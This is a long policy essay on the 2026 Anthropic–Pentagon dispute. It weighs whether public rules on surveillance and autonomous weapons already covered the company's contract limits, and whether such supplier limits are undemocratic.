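Anthropic's contract terms bound the military only loosely, so it matters whether public rules already covered the same ground. Gabriela Ramos's *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* (2026), a Project Syndicate column that the Jakarta Post printed on 8 April, argues that they did not. Ramos is a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and oversaw its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. She apparently wrote the column in March, since she says the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk "earlier this month". She mentions the company's lawsuit but not the injunction of 26 March, so her argument does not account for what the courts did.

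### Ramos's argument

Ramos's case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Bans on mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons are basic ethical limits, which public rules should contain.
2. Public rules did not secure these limits, so a private company had to insist on them.
3. Therefore the systems meant to protect the public from dangerous technology have failed.

Ramos reasonably sets aside Anthropic's motives, since a company that refused purely for publicity would expose the same gap in the law as one that refused on principle. But this also makes the refusal fairly weak evidence that public rules failed. American law would have been the same if Anthropic had signed, and companies often turn down business that the law allows. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of some of its drugs to stop prisons from using them in executions, which are legal in many American states. A supporter of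 the death penalty would think Pfizer held a different opinion, not that public rules had failed. The answer therefore depends mostly on what the law contained in February 2026 and whether it should have contained more.

Ramos blames the state of the rules on competition for investment. A handful of American companies dominate frontier AI, and Ramos thinks governments are reluctant to impose rules that might drive these companies away. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, she writes, press coverage focused on the money France had secured from large technology companies. The defining image of the next summit, in India in February 2026, was Prime Minister Narendra Modi surrounded by chief executives, including Amodei.

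Fear of driving AI companies away may well explain weak civilian rules, but it doesn't fit the Pentagon's behaviour well. A government with that fear would be unlikely to threaten to blacklist one of the most successful AI companies. The European Union's AI Act, which Ramos calls the most ambitious attempt so far, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it is hard to see how that exemption attracts data centres. Fear of rival armies is a more likely cause of weak military rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that senior defence officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

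### Autonomous weapons: a review instead of a ban

The main American rule on autonomous weapons in February 2026 was the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most of them in two rounds.

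The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator picks an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and the weapon may then track it and time the shot. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, even if an operator supervises it. A drone programmed to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous under this definition, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

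The Congressional Research Service describes human judgment here as a broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person does not have to approve each shot. A commander who understood an autonomous drone's limits and sent it into a valley known to contain only enemy armour could meet the standard without choosing any individual tank.

Three officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three officials must approve it again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. They must verify that the design keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that the weapon stops or asks an operator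 for more input if it can't. They also need a legal review and results from tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering in February 2026, would have been one of the three officials reviewing a new weapon before development, and he was also the official pressing Anthropic to drop its ban.

Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that protect bases or crewed ships from sudden attack by firing at incoming missiles, as the navy's Phalanx gun has done since the 1980s. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate testing rules. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises the waiver, the lack of transparency,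 and the failure to define an "appropriate level" of judgment.

American diplomats have defended that vagueness as deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. This is a reasonable argument for a flexible standard, since a crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate like officers planning a raid. But the flexibility also makes a breach hard to identify from outside. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to destroy a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

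#### How close the directive comes to Anthropic's limit

Ramos describes a basic ethical limit, but Anthropic's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the guardrails they need do not exist yet. A public rule based on this objection would bar fielding the weapons until they work and people can supervise them properly, which is roughly what the directive is for.

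In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Jordan Schneider interviewed Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive during the Biden administration. Horowitz agreed with Anthropic that large language models are not ready for autonomous weapons. He said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not asking Anthropic for such weapons, and he found it hard to imagine one passing the department's own review. If he is right, the directive and Anthropic's contract term would have stopped the same weapon in 2026. Horowitz has some stake in the directive, and his prediction assumes that officials would apply it honestly. Still, his account seriously weakens the claim that only a company was insisting on this limit.

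A clearer gap in the directive is that it excludes software that isn't itself a weapon system. A model that only proposes targets to an officer, as Claude reportedly did through Maven, may therefore never reach the senior review. Anthropic's red line would not have closed this gap either. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

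#### Who can change the directive

The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the department 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews afterwards. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that month, concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that the deadline passed in early September. No revised text appears to be public.

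Congress has limited this freedom a little. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why. It must also notify Congress of waivers and, until the end of 2029, report every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Lawmakers would therefore find out about a looser rule, possibly after it took effect, and would have to pass a law to reverse it.

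### What the law of war demands

Horowitz thinks the public debate overrates the directive, which governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. The duty to keep people responsible for using force comes from the law of war. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not launch an attack they expect to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, such as checking what they are about to hit. They have the same duties whether they use an artillery shell or an autonomous drone, and the Pentagon cannot repeal those duties by reissuing the directive.

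Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that these duties fit autonomous weapons poorly. In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It was flying without any link to them when it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. International criminal law generally requires intent, and the operators had chosen a category of target rather than a particular victim, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that prosecutors would struggle to hold anyone responsible. The article also notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons outright.

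The case shows a gap in enforcement more clearly than a gap in the rules. A commander who launches a weapon with no good basis for predicting whom it will hit may already be breaking the duty to take precautions, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that such an attack could violate humanitarian law. But a violation is difficult to prove when nobody saw what the drone detected, and a rule that prosecutors can rarely enforce gives weak protection. Schneider also asked Horowitz how far a supplier could rely on the existing rules if the Pentagon's leaders ignored the law. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, whatever the weapon. He has a point, but his confidence in the rules therefore depends on his confidence in the people applying them.

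### What surveillance law covers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the government often needs a judge's warrant to search someone's home or phone. The Supreme Court has given much less protection to information people give to businesses. It allowed the government to obtain bank records without a warrant in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It limited that approach somewhat in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company.

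A separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, covers surveillance to gather foreign intelligence. To wiretap someone inside the United States under FISA, an agency normally needs an order from a special court, based on evidence that the target is working for a foreign power. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target. Americans' messages to those foreigners end up in the same databases, and agencies have searched for them there without a warrant.

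Congress and the courts have curbed bulk surveillance before, but it took a leak to start the process. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 revealed that the government had for years been collecting the phone records of most Americans under a secret interpretation of a provision on "relevant" business records. A federal appeals court rejected that interpretation in 2015. The USA FREEDOM Act then prohibited domestic bulk collection under FISA the same year, as EPIC's *Government AI is Coming for Your Data* recounts. This history is a reason to be wary of a contract that permits whatever is lawful, because agencies may be relying on an interpretation that outsiders have never seen.

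#### Buying the data instead

FISA and *Carpenter* mainly concern data that the government intercepts or compels a company to hand over. An agency can often avoid both by buying the data. For example, a weather app might record where its users go and sell the records to a data broker, who sells them to the agency. A separate statute limits when phone and internet providers can give customer records directly to the government, but it does not cover most brokers.

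In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT argue that no statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). The brief cites a 2021 memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, took the view that *Carpenter* does not require a warrant for commercially available data. It also cites Ronald Moultrie, the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, who told Senator Ron Wyden in December 2023 that he knew of no legal requirement for a court order to buy data that private companies and foreign adversaries could also buy.

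Courts have not directly ruled on whether Moultrie was right. *Carpenter* can be read as protecting a person's movements however the government learns of them, or as a narrow ruling about phone companies. Intelligence agencies adopted a framework in 2024 for handling sensitive purchased data, but like the weapons directive, it is executive policy and the executive can change it.

AI makes this gap more important because it can combine purchased records far more cheaply than human analysts can. Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon's Fight With Anthropic* reports Wyden's warning that the government could build a profile of every American by combining the data it buys. Surveillance law mostly regulates how an agency gets data and puts far fewer limits on what the agency may infer from data it already has. Amodei's complaint that the law "has not yet caught up" and Ramos's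 claim that public rules did not secure a basic limit are both strongest on this point.

### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon maintained that existing law already set the necessary limits. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the day before the deadline that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military did not want to use AI for it. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that he also said the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* reports that Michael also argued the department would never conduct mass domestic surveillance because it was unlawful.

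Parnell was largely right about surveillance if he meant intercepting Americans' calls in bulk or forcing phone companies to hand over everyone's records. But Anthropic's term also covered bulk analysis of purchased data, and the Pentagon had told a senator in 2023 that it needed no court order to buy such data. Both sides could therefore say "mass surveillance" and mean different things, which obscured their legal disagreement.

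His sentence about weapons describes an intention, which is weaker than a rule. The directive allows the Pentagon to develop weapons that select targets without further human action if the right officials approve. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that a defence official said in June that a human is always in the loop, meaning that a person always takes part in the decision to attack. It also reported Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's reply that current law was not keeping up. The official may have described current practice accurately, but the directive does not require it.

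The Pentagon might have had no plans for either use. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said it "seems unlikely" that the department wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) also quotes the surveillance researcher Matthew Guariglia, who thinks people should watch what the government is capable of, because "use cases tend to come later". Horowitz also worries about AI-enabled mass surveillance, but more by other agencies than by the Pentagon. There is little evidence of an actual plan, but the case for a legal limit doesn't depend on one, because a limit is also meant to restrain future officials.

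### When a permissive rule is a democratic choice

Elected officials may not have wanted the bans whose absence Ramos treats as a failure. There is good evidence of this for weapons. The Obama administration issued the directive in 2012, the first Trump administration kept it, and the Biden administration reissued it with the same basic standard. In a 2018 white paper, the US government argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The United States has declined to join the roughly 30 countries that want a pre-emptive ban. Congress addressed the directive or the weapons in three successive defence policy acts, each time asking for information rather than prohibiting anything.

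A serious argument supports this choice. Horowitz compares an autonomous weapon with an 18-year-old soldier "on their fifth cigarette" and says that if the machine hits the right target more often, and a person remains accountable, the ethical case against it is not very persuasive. Ramos could answer that basic limits should hold whatever a majority prefers, as constitutional rights do. But she would then be saying that the public rules are wrong, and she would need an argument against autonomous weapons themselves, which her column does not offer. The choice is also still open, since a Senate committee approved stricter rules in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

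The same defence is much weaker for purchased data. Congress prohibited bulk collection under FISA in 2015, but agencies can now buy some of the data that the prohibition was meant to keep from them. According to the digital rights group EFF, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this loophole in 2024, but the Senate stopped it. The practice continues because the two chambers did not agree to end it, not because they decided to authorise it. Members of Congress have known about these purchases for years, so ignorance alone doesn't explain their inaction. Voters know less, since the agencies keep many of the details secret. The data loophole therefore seems to be a failure of public rules, while the lack of a weapons ban looks more like a policy that Ramos opposes.

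### What the courts protected

By the time the Jakarta Post printed the column, Judge Lin had blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" in a passage that EFF quotes. Ramos's conclusion is too broad, because a system in which a judge can stop the president from punishing a company for its opinions has not failed completely.

Judge Lin's order protected the company's speech and its right to a fair process. It did not make any weapon illegal or protect Americans whose location data the Pentagon buys. She could hardly have gone further, because nobody had asked her to rule on whether either use was lawful. The D.C. Circuit's September decision then left suppliers of defence systems with less protection than she had given them.

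A company in Anthropic's position can also get into court much more easily than the people its surveillance limit was meant to protect. Anthropic could sue because the government had announced the punishment on social media. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had collected, or would soon collect, their communications. People who cannot find out that they are being secretly watched usually cannot challenge it, so the courts are a poor substitute for a clear surveillance statute.

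### Three other diagnoses

Other commentators also concluded that company limits were a poor substitute for public ones, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), published by the London think tank on 4 March, comes closest to Ramos. It warns that contract negotiations, instead of legislatures and international forums, now settle the most important questions about how governments may use AI. But it considers supplier restrictions normal, since such terms are extremely common, and it puts less weight on investment than Ramos does. The main obstacle it identifies is that the United States and China have shown little interest in the cooperation that a binding treaty would need. This explains the lack of public rules on weapons better than Ramos's account does, but it is a poor explanation for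 the lack of rules on surveillance of Americans, because Congress could close the data loophole without China's cooperation.

Chatham House overstates the gap when it calls existing governance frameworks voluntary. The law of war binds the United States, and the directive binds the Pentagon until someone changes it. The comment also contrasts AI with aviation, which has binding treaties, but the main one, the 1944 Chicago Convention, does not apply to military aircraft. Nuclear weapons, its other main example, are a better comparison because even deep rivals have agreed to binding limits on them.

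Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, conclude much less from the refusal than Ramos does. In their view, a buyer with unusual needs and a seller with conditions had failed to agree, which sounds "like a normal day at the procurement office". They consider the government's retaliation the abnormal part. They also point out that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of models with public weights, so it could have obtained AI even if every large company had refused.

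Sanders and Schneier still want new law, but they make it depend on public opinion. If the Pentagon is demanding uses the public finds unacceptable, they say Congress should restrict those military activities, and if the public dislikes how the government treated Anthropic, Congress should strengthen the protections around procurement. Ramos assumes that the two limits belong in public rules. Sanders and Schneier let the public decide that, which makes their position easier to defend against the objection that permissive rules can be a democratic choice. Its weakness is that the public would have to know what the Pentagon does with AI, and much of that is classified.

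Sharon Strover (2026), a communication professor at the University of Texas, doubts in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* that public rules are enough. She argues that Americans already live with extensive surveillance that public bodies have accepted. In cities of more than a million people, she reports, about 77% of police departments use software to predict crime and 92% analyse social networks in investigations. Her other example is the Patriot Act of 2001, which expanded surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks with only one senator voting against it. Congress passed that law in the ordinary way, so legislatures can create the problem that Ramos wants them to fix.

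Strover's police figures are weak evidence of what the Pentagon would do with Claude, but they support Horowitz's view that other agencies may be the greater danger. She and Ramos disagree mainly about the remedy. Ramos wants governments to build institutions and pass laws, whereas Strover thinks regulation may invite new abuses unless the public can hold the regulators to account. The record on purchased data since 2015 partly supports her. Congress passed a real prohibition, and agencies found a lawful way to get similar information without most of the public noticing.

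## Is it undemocratic for a company to limit military use?

Where the law leaves a use of AI open, as it seems to for much analysis of purchased data, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit there is. Hegseth considered that illegitimate whatever the limit said. In his post of 27 February, which the Northern District of California reproduced in its August order, he wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His complaint relies on an argument with three premises:

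1. What the military may do with AI is a public question.
2. In a democracy, bodies that answer to the public should settle public questions.
3. A supplier that restricts how the military uses its AI settles this question itself.
4. Therefore suppliers should not impose such restrictions.

Almost everyone in the debate accepts the first two premises, including people who disagree about nearly everything else. The third is much less secure.

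### Two camps with the same premises

Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, defended the Pentagon in The Washington Times (2026) three days before the deadline. He thinks industry should supply the tools and elected leaders should decide how to use them, because voters can remove leaders who fight a bad war but cannot remove a contractor. He wrote that Ford built B-24 bombers during the Second World War without asking to review target lists, and that Oshkosh Defense sells the military armoured vehicles without publicly questioning where they will go.

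The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its position, as O’Neill (2026) summarised it in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, was that private companies should not dictate the terms of war. After Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, added that a company cannot expect "the benefits of becoming embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto". Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, but their opposition to the blacklisting does not mean they endorse the restrictions.

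Fried's Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?*, gives more practical reasons for the Pentagon's position. Terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are imprecise, and deciding what they mean takes legal and political judgement. If every supplier has its own restrictions, an operation could comply with one company's policy and violate another's. And once the military depends on a model, a supplier that can cut off access has a "de facto veto". Leamer and Thayer go further than Fried, who doesn't conclude that suppliers must accept all lawful uses and leaves companies some role in shaping norms.

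Her first two reasons are weaker than they look. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is at least as vague as Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon also created a patchwork itself when it agreed to different limits with OpenAI and Google within about two months. Her point about relying on a supplier is harder to answer, because its strength depends on how easily the military could manage without that supplier.

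Gantt shares the first two premises but not the politics. He agrees with both red lines and calls the designation "a brazen abuse of power", but he objects to "reverse regulation", his term for private firms dictating how public bodies may use a critical technology. He grants that restrictions on use are legal and common, and worries about them only when they reach basic questions of privacy and national security. Anthropic's leaders hold no public office, may not share the public's values, and do not answer to voters for the conditions they set. Gantt concludes that Congress should write the limits. He notes that Anthropic itself asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" in June 2026, when the government forced it to disable its newest models.

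The two camps disagree about which public body has the authority to decide and whether it has already done so. Leamer and Thayer think the Pentagon has that authority and has already decided to allow all lawful uses. Gantt thinks Congress should decide but hasn't.

Leamer's and Gantt's positions offer little guidance on what Anthropic should have done on 27 February. Leamer advises the Pentagon to buy from companies that won't object. Gantt advises Congress to legislate, but it could not have passed a statute by that Friday afternoon. Anthropic could accept the clause, keep its restrictions or stop selling to the military. Accepting the clause would have removed two limits that Gantt supports, and Congress had nothing ready to replace them. His argument is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but a much weaker reason for Anthropic to have accepted the clause.

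### What a restriction decides

If Congress bans a use of AI, the military may not use any AI tool for it, whereas Anthropic's contract only barred the military from using Claude. The third premise equates the two restrictions, as does Gantt when he writes that Anthropic was deciding "on behalf of almost 350 million Americans" what the military may do with a critical technology. The Pentagon could have used another company's model for the same purpose. Hegseth told Anthropic at the 24 February meeting that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", according to the Northern District of California.

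The restrictions were partly a decision by accountable officials, even though Anthropic proposed them, because a contract needs the customer's agreement. The Pentagon, whose officials answer to an elected president, began using Claude while both restrictions were in force. Later officials wanted different terms, and they were free to insist on them or stop using Claude.

Gantt's better objection is that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted the red lines, voters would have lost information about the administration's approach to military AI. He is right, but voters would have learned just as little from a quiet agreement to all lawful uses. Publishing the terms would fix the problem in both cases.

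He also argues that Anthropic displaces democracy more completely than an ordinary lobbyist, because Exxon openly pursues its own interests when it lobbies Congress, whereas Anthropic claims to act for everyone. This difference in motive does not seem to matter that much. A successful lobbyist changes the law for the whole country, including people who never deal with the company, while Anthropic's terms apply only to its own customers, whatever its motives.

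The objection is stronger against Anthropic's red line on surveillance than against its red line on weapons. Anthropic's case on weapons was mostly technical. In January Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not second-guessing its conduct of operations. A manufacturer that rates a crane for ten tonnes isn't taking a decision away from Congress. Anthropic had a technical worry about surveillance too, but its main complaint was that the law had not caught up with AI. It also told Lin's court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". That is a political judgement, and Gantt can fairly ask why a company should make it. But Congress has also left a bigger gap in the law on surveillance than on weapons, which weakens his argument.

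### Whether democracy requires cooperation

Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, objected to company limits on military use by asking whether the military should answer to "our elected leaders, or corporate executives". He argued that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Under Anthropic's terms, the company would have some say in those decisions.

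The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) replied the day before Lin's injunction. He thinks Luckey's phrase "believe in democracy" conflates two very different ideas, that elected leaders should direct the military and that private citizens must help them do whatever they decide. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. Wiblin argues that a democracy has to let people turn down projects they oppose without crushing retaliation, and he associates offers people aren't allowed to refuse with China and North Korea.

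Wiblin's argument seems right as an answer to the claim that refusing is undemocratic, though he overstates it a little, because democracies do sometimes compel people to help. The United States drafted soldiers until 1973, but under statutes that Congress debated and that exempted conscientious objectors. Congress also passed the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to invoke. The government didn't use it, and instead punished Anthropic through procurement law and social media posts.

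Wiblin's reply is also less complete when a company wants to keep selling. A pacifist who refuses to work in an arms factory takes no part in what it makes, but Anthropic wanted to take part on its own conditions. Luckey can reasonably ask who interprets those conditions while such a contract runs. Wiblin concedes some of this, since he thinks the practical trouble of dealing with a supplier's moral qualms could be a good reason for the government to end the contract and buy elsewhere.

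The concession does little to weaken Wiblin's argument, because a government that can leave the contract keeps control of the decision. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the same freedom in the government's favor, holding in the passage Reason reprinted that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon "to continue a contractual relationship" that it saw as a security risk. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted secretary of defence might even welcome contractual limits as a guard against a less scrupulous successor. Those limits would offer only weak protection, since the successor could cancel the contract.

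### Refusing to sell

The AFPI's position is narrower than Hegseth's rhetoric. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and objects only when a company becomes part of military systems and keeps a veto. A company puts very different amounts of pressure on a government by refusing to sell, selling on conditions, or pulling out during an operation.

In June 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven when it expired in 2019. The Pentagon was using Google's AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Fried thinks comparing the Anthropic dispute to Maven is misleading, because it makes the dispute look like an argument about ethics when the real issue is who controls a critical capability. But Maven is also informative about control, because Google's decision changed who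 did the work while the Pentagon still decided whether to continue it. The Pentagon kept the project going with other contractors, and by 2026 Palantir's Maven Smart System was running Claude.

Leamer's own example supports the same conclusion, because Ford, the company Leamer holds up as a model, had turned down war work on political grounds. In 1940, before the United States entered the war, Henry Ford refused to build Rolls-Royce Merlin engines for Britain because he would not supply a foreign country that was fighting. American officials, who had arranged the order, took it to a competitor, Packard, which built the engines.

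### Selling on conditions

Drug makers that bar the use of their products in executions offer a closer comparison with Anthropic, because they still sell to the government. Under the policy Pfizer announced in 2016, government buyers of certain drugs must certify that they will use them only for patient care, not for any penal purpose. More than twenty American and European companies had already adopted similar restrictions. Pfizer's decision closed the last open-market source of federally approved drugs for lethal injection, which means every major supplier had refused to sell drugs for that use.

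The refusals did not abolish the death penalty. Legislatures kept the final say, but they had to act to exercise it. Some states bought drugs from small pharmacies and passed laws to keep the sellers' names secret. Others changed the method. Utah brought back the firing squad as a fallback in 2015, Oklahoma authorised nitrogen gas the same year, and Alabama carried out the first nitrogen execution in 2024.

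In some places, however, the companies came close to settling the question. Ohio carried out no executions for years after July 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, said he feared that manufacturers would stop selling the state medicines for patients if it used their drugs to kill prisoners. A company has limited power over a government when it withholds one product for one purpose. It has much more if it can also threaten supplies the government needs for something else, and it is then much more plausible to call its condition undemocratic.

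A drug maker has also enforced a condition on the use of its product in court. In July 2018 a Nevada judge halted an execution hours before it was due, after the manufacturer Alvogen complained that the state had obtained its sedative by subterfuge. AI companies may find this harder, because delaying an execution endangers nobody, while a judge could not be sure that it was safe to stop the military from using a model in wartime.

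The D.C. Circuit's September ruling makes it riskier for defence suppliers to set any conditions. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" in the procurement statute to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, so the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson objected in dissent that this reading makes any contractor a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, but Henderson's description of the ruling seems accurate.

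On the majority's reading, Congress let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that sets conditions, but it did not oblige the supplier to drop them. The statute therefore does not fully settle the democratic argument, although defenders of the Pentagon might say it does because Congress wrote it.

### Withdrawing during an operation

The clearest case of a private veto would be a company cutting off its model in the middle of a battle. The company would be overriding a decision that public officials had already made, when they could not replace the model and soldiers might die as a result. This was the case that worried the appeals judges. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

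Anthropic could not have done this deliberately. Lin found that a deployed Claude model doesn't change until someone replaces it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Anthropic could have declined to supply the next version, leaving the military with an ageing model, but such a withdrawal takes months. Amodei also said that the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit Claude's use "in an ad hoc manner". The Pentagon disputes part of his statement, citing the executive's question about one operation and the suggestion that officials should call Anthropic for exceptions.

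Trained refusals are harder to classify. Anthropic decides on them long before an operation, but an analyst may discover one only when Claude declines an urgent request, which looks to the analyst just like a withdrawal. Katsas was right to take this problem seriously. Testing and a plain list of what the model will refuse would reduce it, and neither requires the supplier to accept all lawful uses.

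The agreement OpenAI describes arguably gives it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. If OpenAI controls its safety software in the cloud, as it says, it could block a request as it arrives. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement within hours of denouncing Anthropic for seeking a veto. Wiblin says the government also accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

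### Sole suppliers and dependence

If only one company could supply a capability, its restriction would work much like a ban, and the third premise would be nearly true. The situation in early 2026 was a mild version of this. Officials expected trouble replacing Claude, but according to Michael, they had moved most classified work to other models by September. Anthropic could make the Pentagon's choice slower and more expensive for a few months, but it couldn't decide for the Pentagon.

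A real monopoly would strengthen the case for public intervention, but it would not mean that the supplier must accept whatever terms the Pentagon wants. The government could pay a competitor to catch up, build its own model or use legal compulsion. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, but it is unclear whether he could use it to make a company remove restrictions from its product. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

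Legislatures typically require businesses that customers cannot avoid, such as railways and electricity companies, to serve everyone on reasonable terms. If the military could not function without one company's model, Congress could impose a similar duty and decide which conditions count as reasonable. That should satisfy Gantt, since elected representatives would then set the limits.

Until Congress acts, a supplier with that much power should probably accept duties that an ordinary one would not. It could keep its restrictions few and publish them, give the military enough notice to find a replacement, and promise not to cut off an operation already under way. Anthropic's conduct fits this standard fairly well, since it had narrowed its demands to two and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

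If all the leading AI companies banned the same use, the ban would work as national policy until the Pentagon found a way round it, perhaps by adapting models with public weights. The ban might be good evidence that the technology wasn't ready if each company had decided on it separately, but companies that agreed on it together could face an antitrust case. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against defence lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused court appointments until the city raised their fees. AI companies could reply that they were not after money, but a pact among competitors to withhold something from the government resembles private legislation more than any other kind of company limit does.

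A military partly controls how much it depends on a supplier, which is a separate matter from the supplier's market power. Even with eight suppliers, it can depend on one of them in the short term if it has built a targeting system around that company's model. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, based the government's claim on this kind of dependence in April. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports his view that if Claude is built into sensitive military systems, the armed forces must be able to use it without restrictions. A buyer can reasonably insist on this before it integrates a model, but the demand is less persuasive afterwards if the buyer knew about the restrictions when it integrated the model. Michael himself called relying on a single model a mistake, and using several suppliers removes most of the problem even if each of them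 keeps its conditions.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the danger goes well beyond procurement. As Wiblin summarises him, if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, any company that builds it is creating a power base that could rival the US military, and no government will tolerate that. Wiblin accepts much of this but doubts that it explains the Pentagon's behaviour. He argues that a government with that fear would act on the whole industry and propose legislation, instead of punishing one company over a contract. An "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't help much, he adds, because a company that signs it remains just as powerful.

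### What the public thinks

Pollsters asked Americans about the dispute while it was happening. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI* (2026) reports a survey conducted two days before the deadline for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. YouGov (2026) ran its poll with The Economist in early March, and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a poll from almost the same days. The table paraphrases the questions based on the pollsters' descriptions.

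| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 US adults | Allow companies to restrict use of their technology, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or require them to give the military full access to ensure national security | 53% allow restrictions, 29% require access |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | 1,563 US adult citizens | Companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their AI tools, or the military should be able to use them any way it wants | 44% companies, 25% military |
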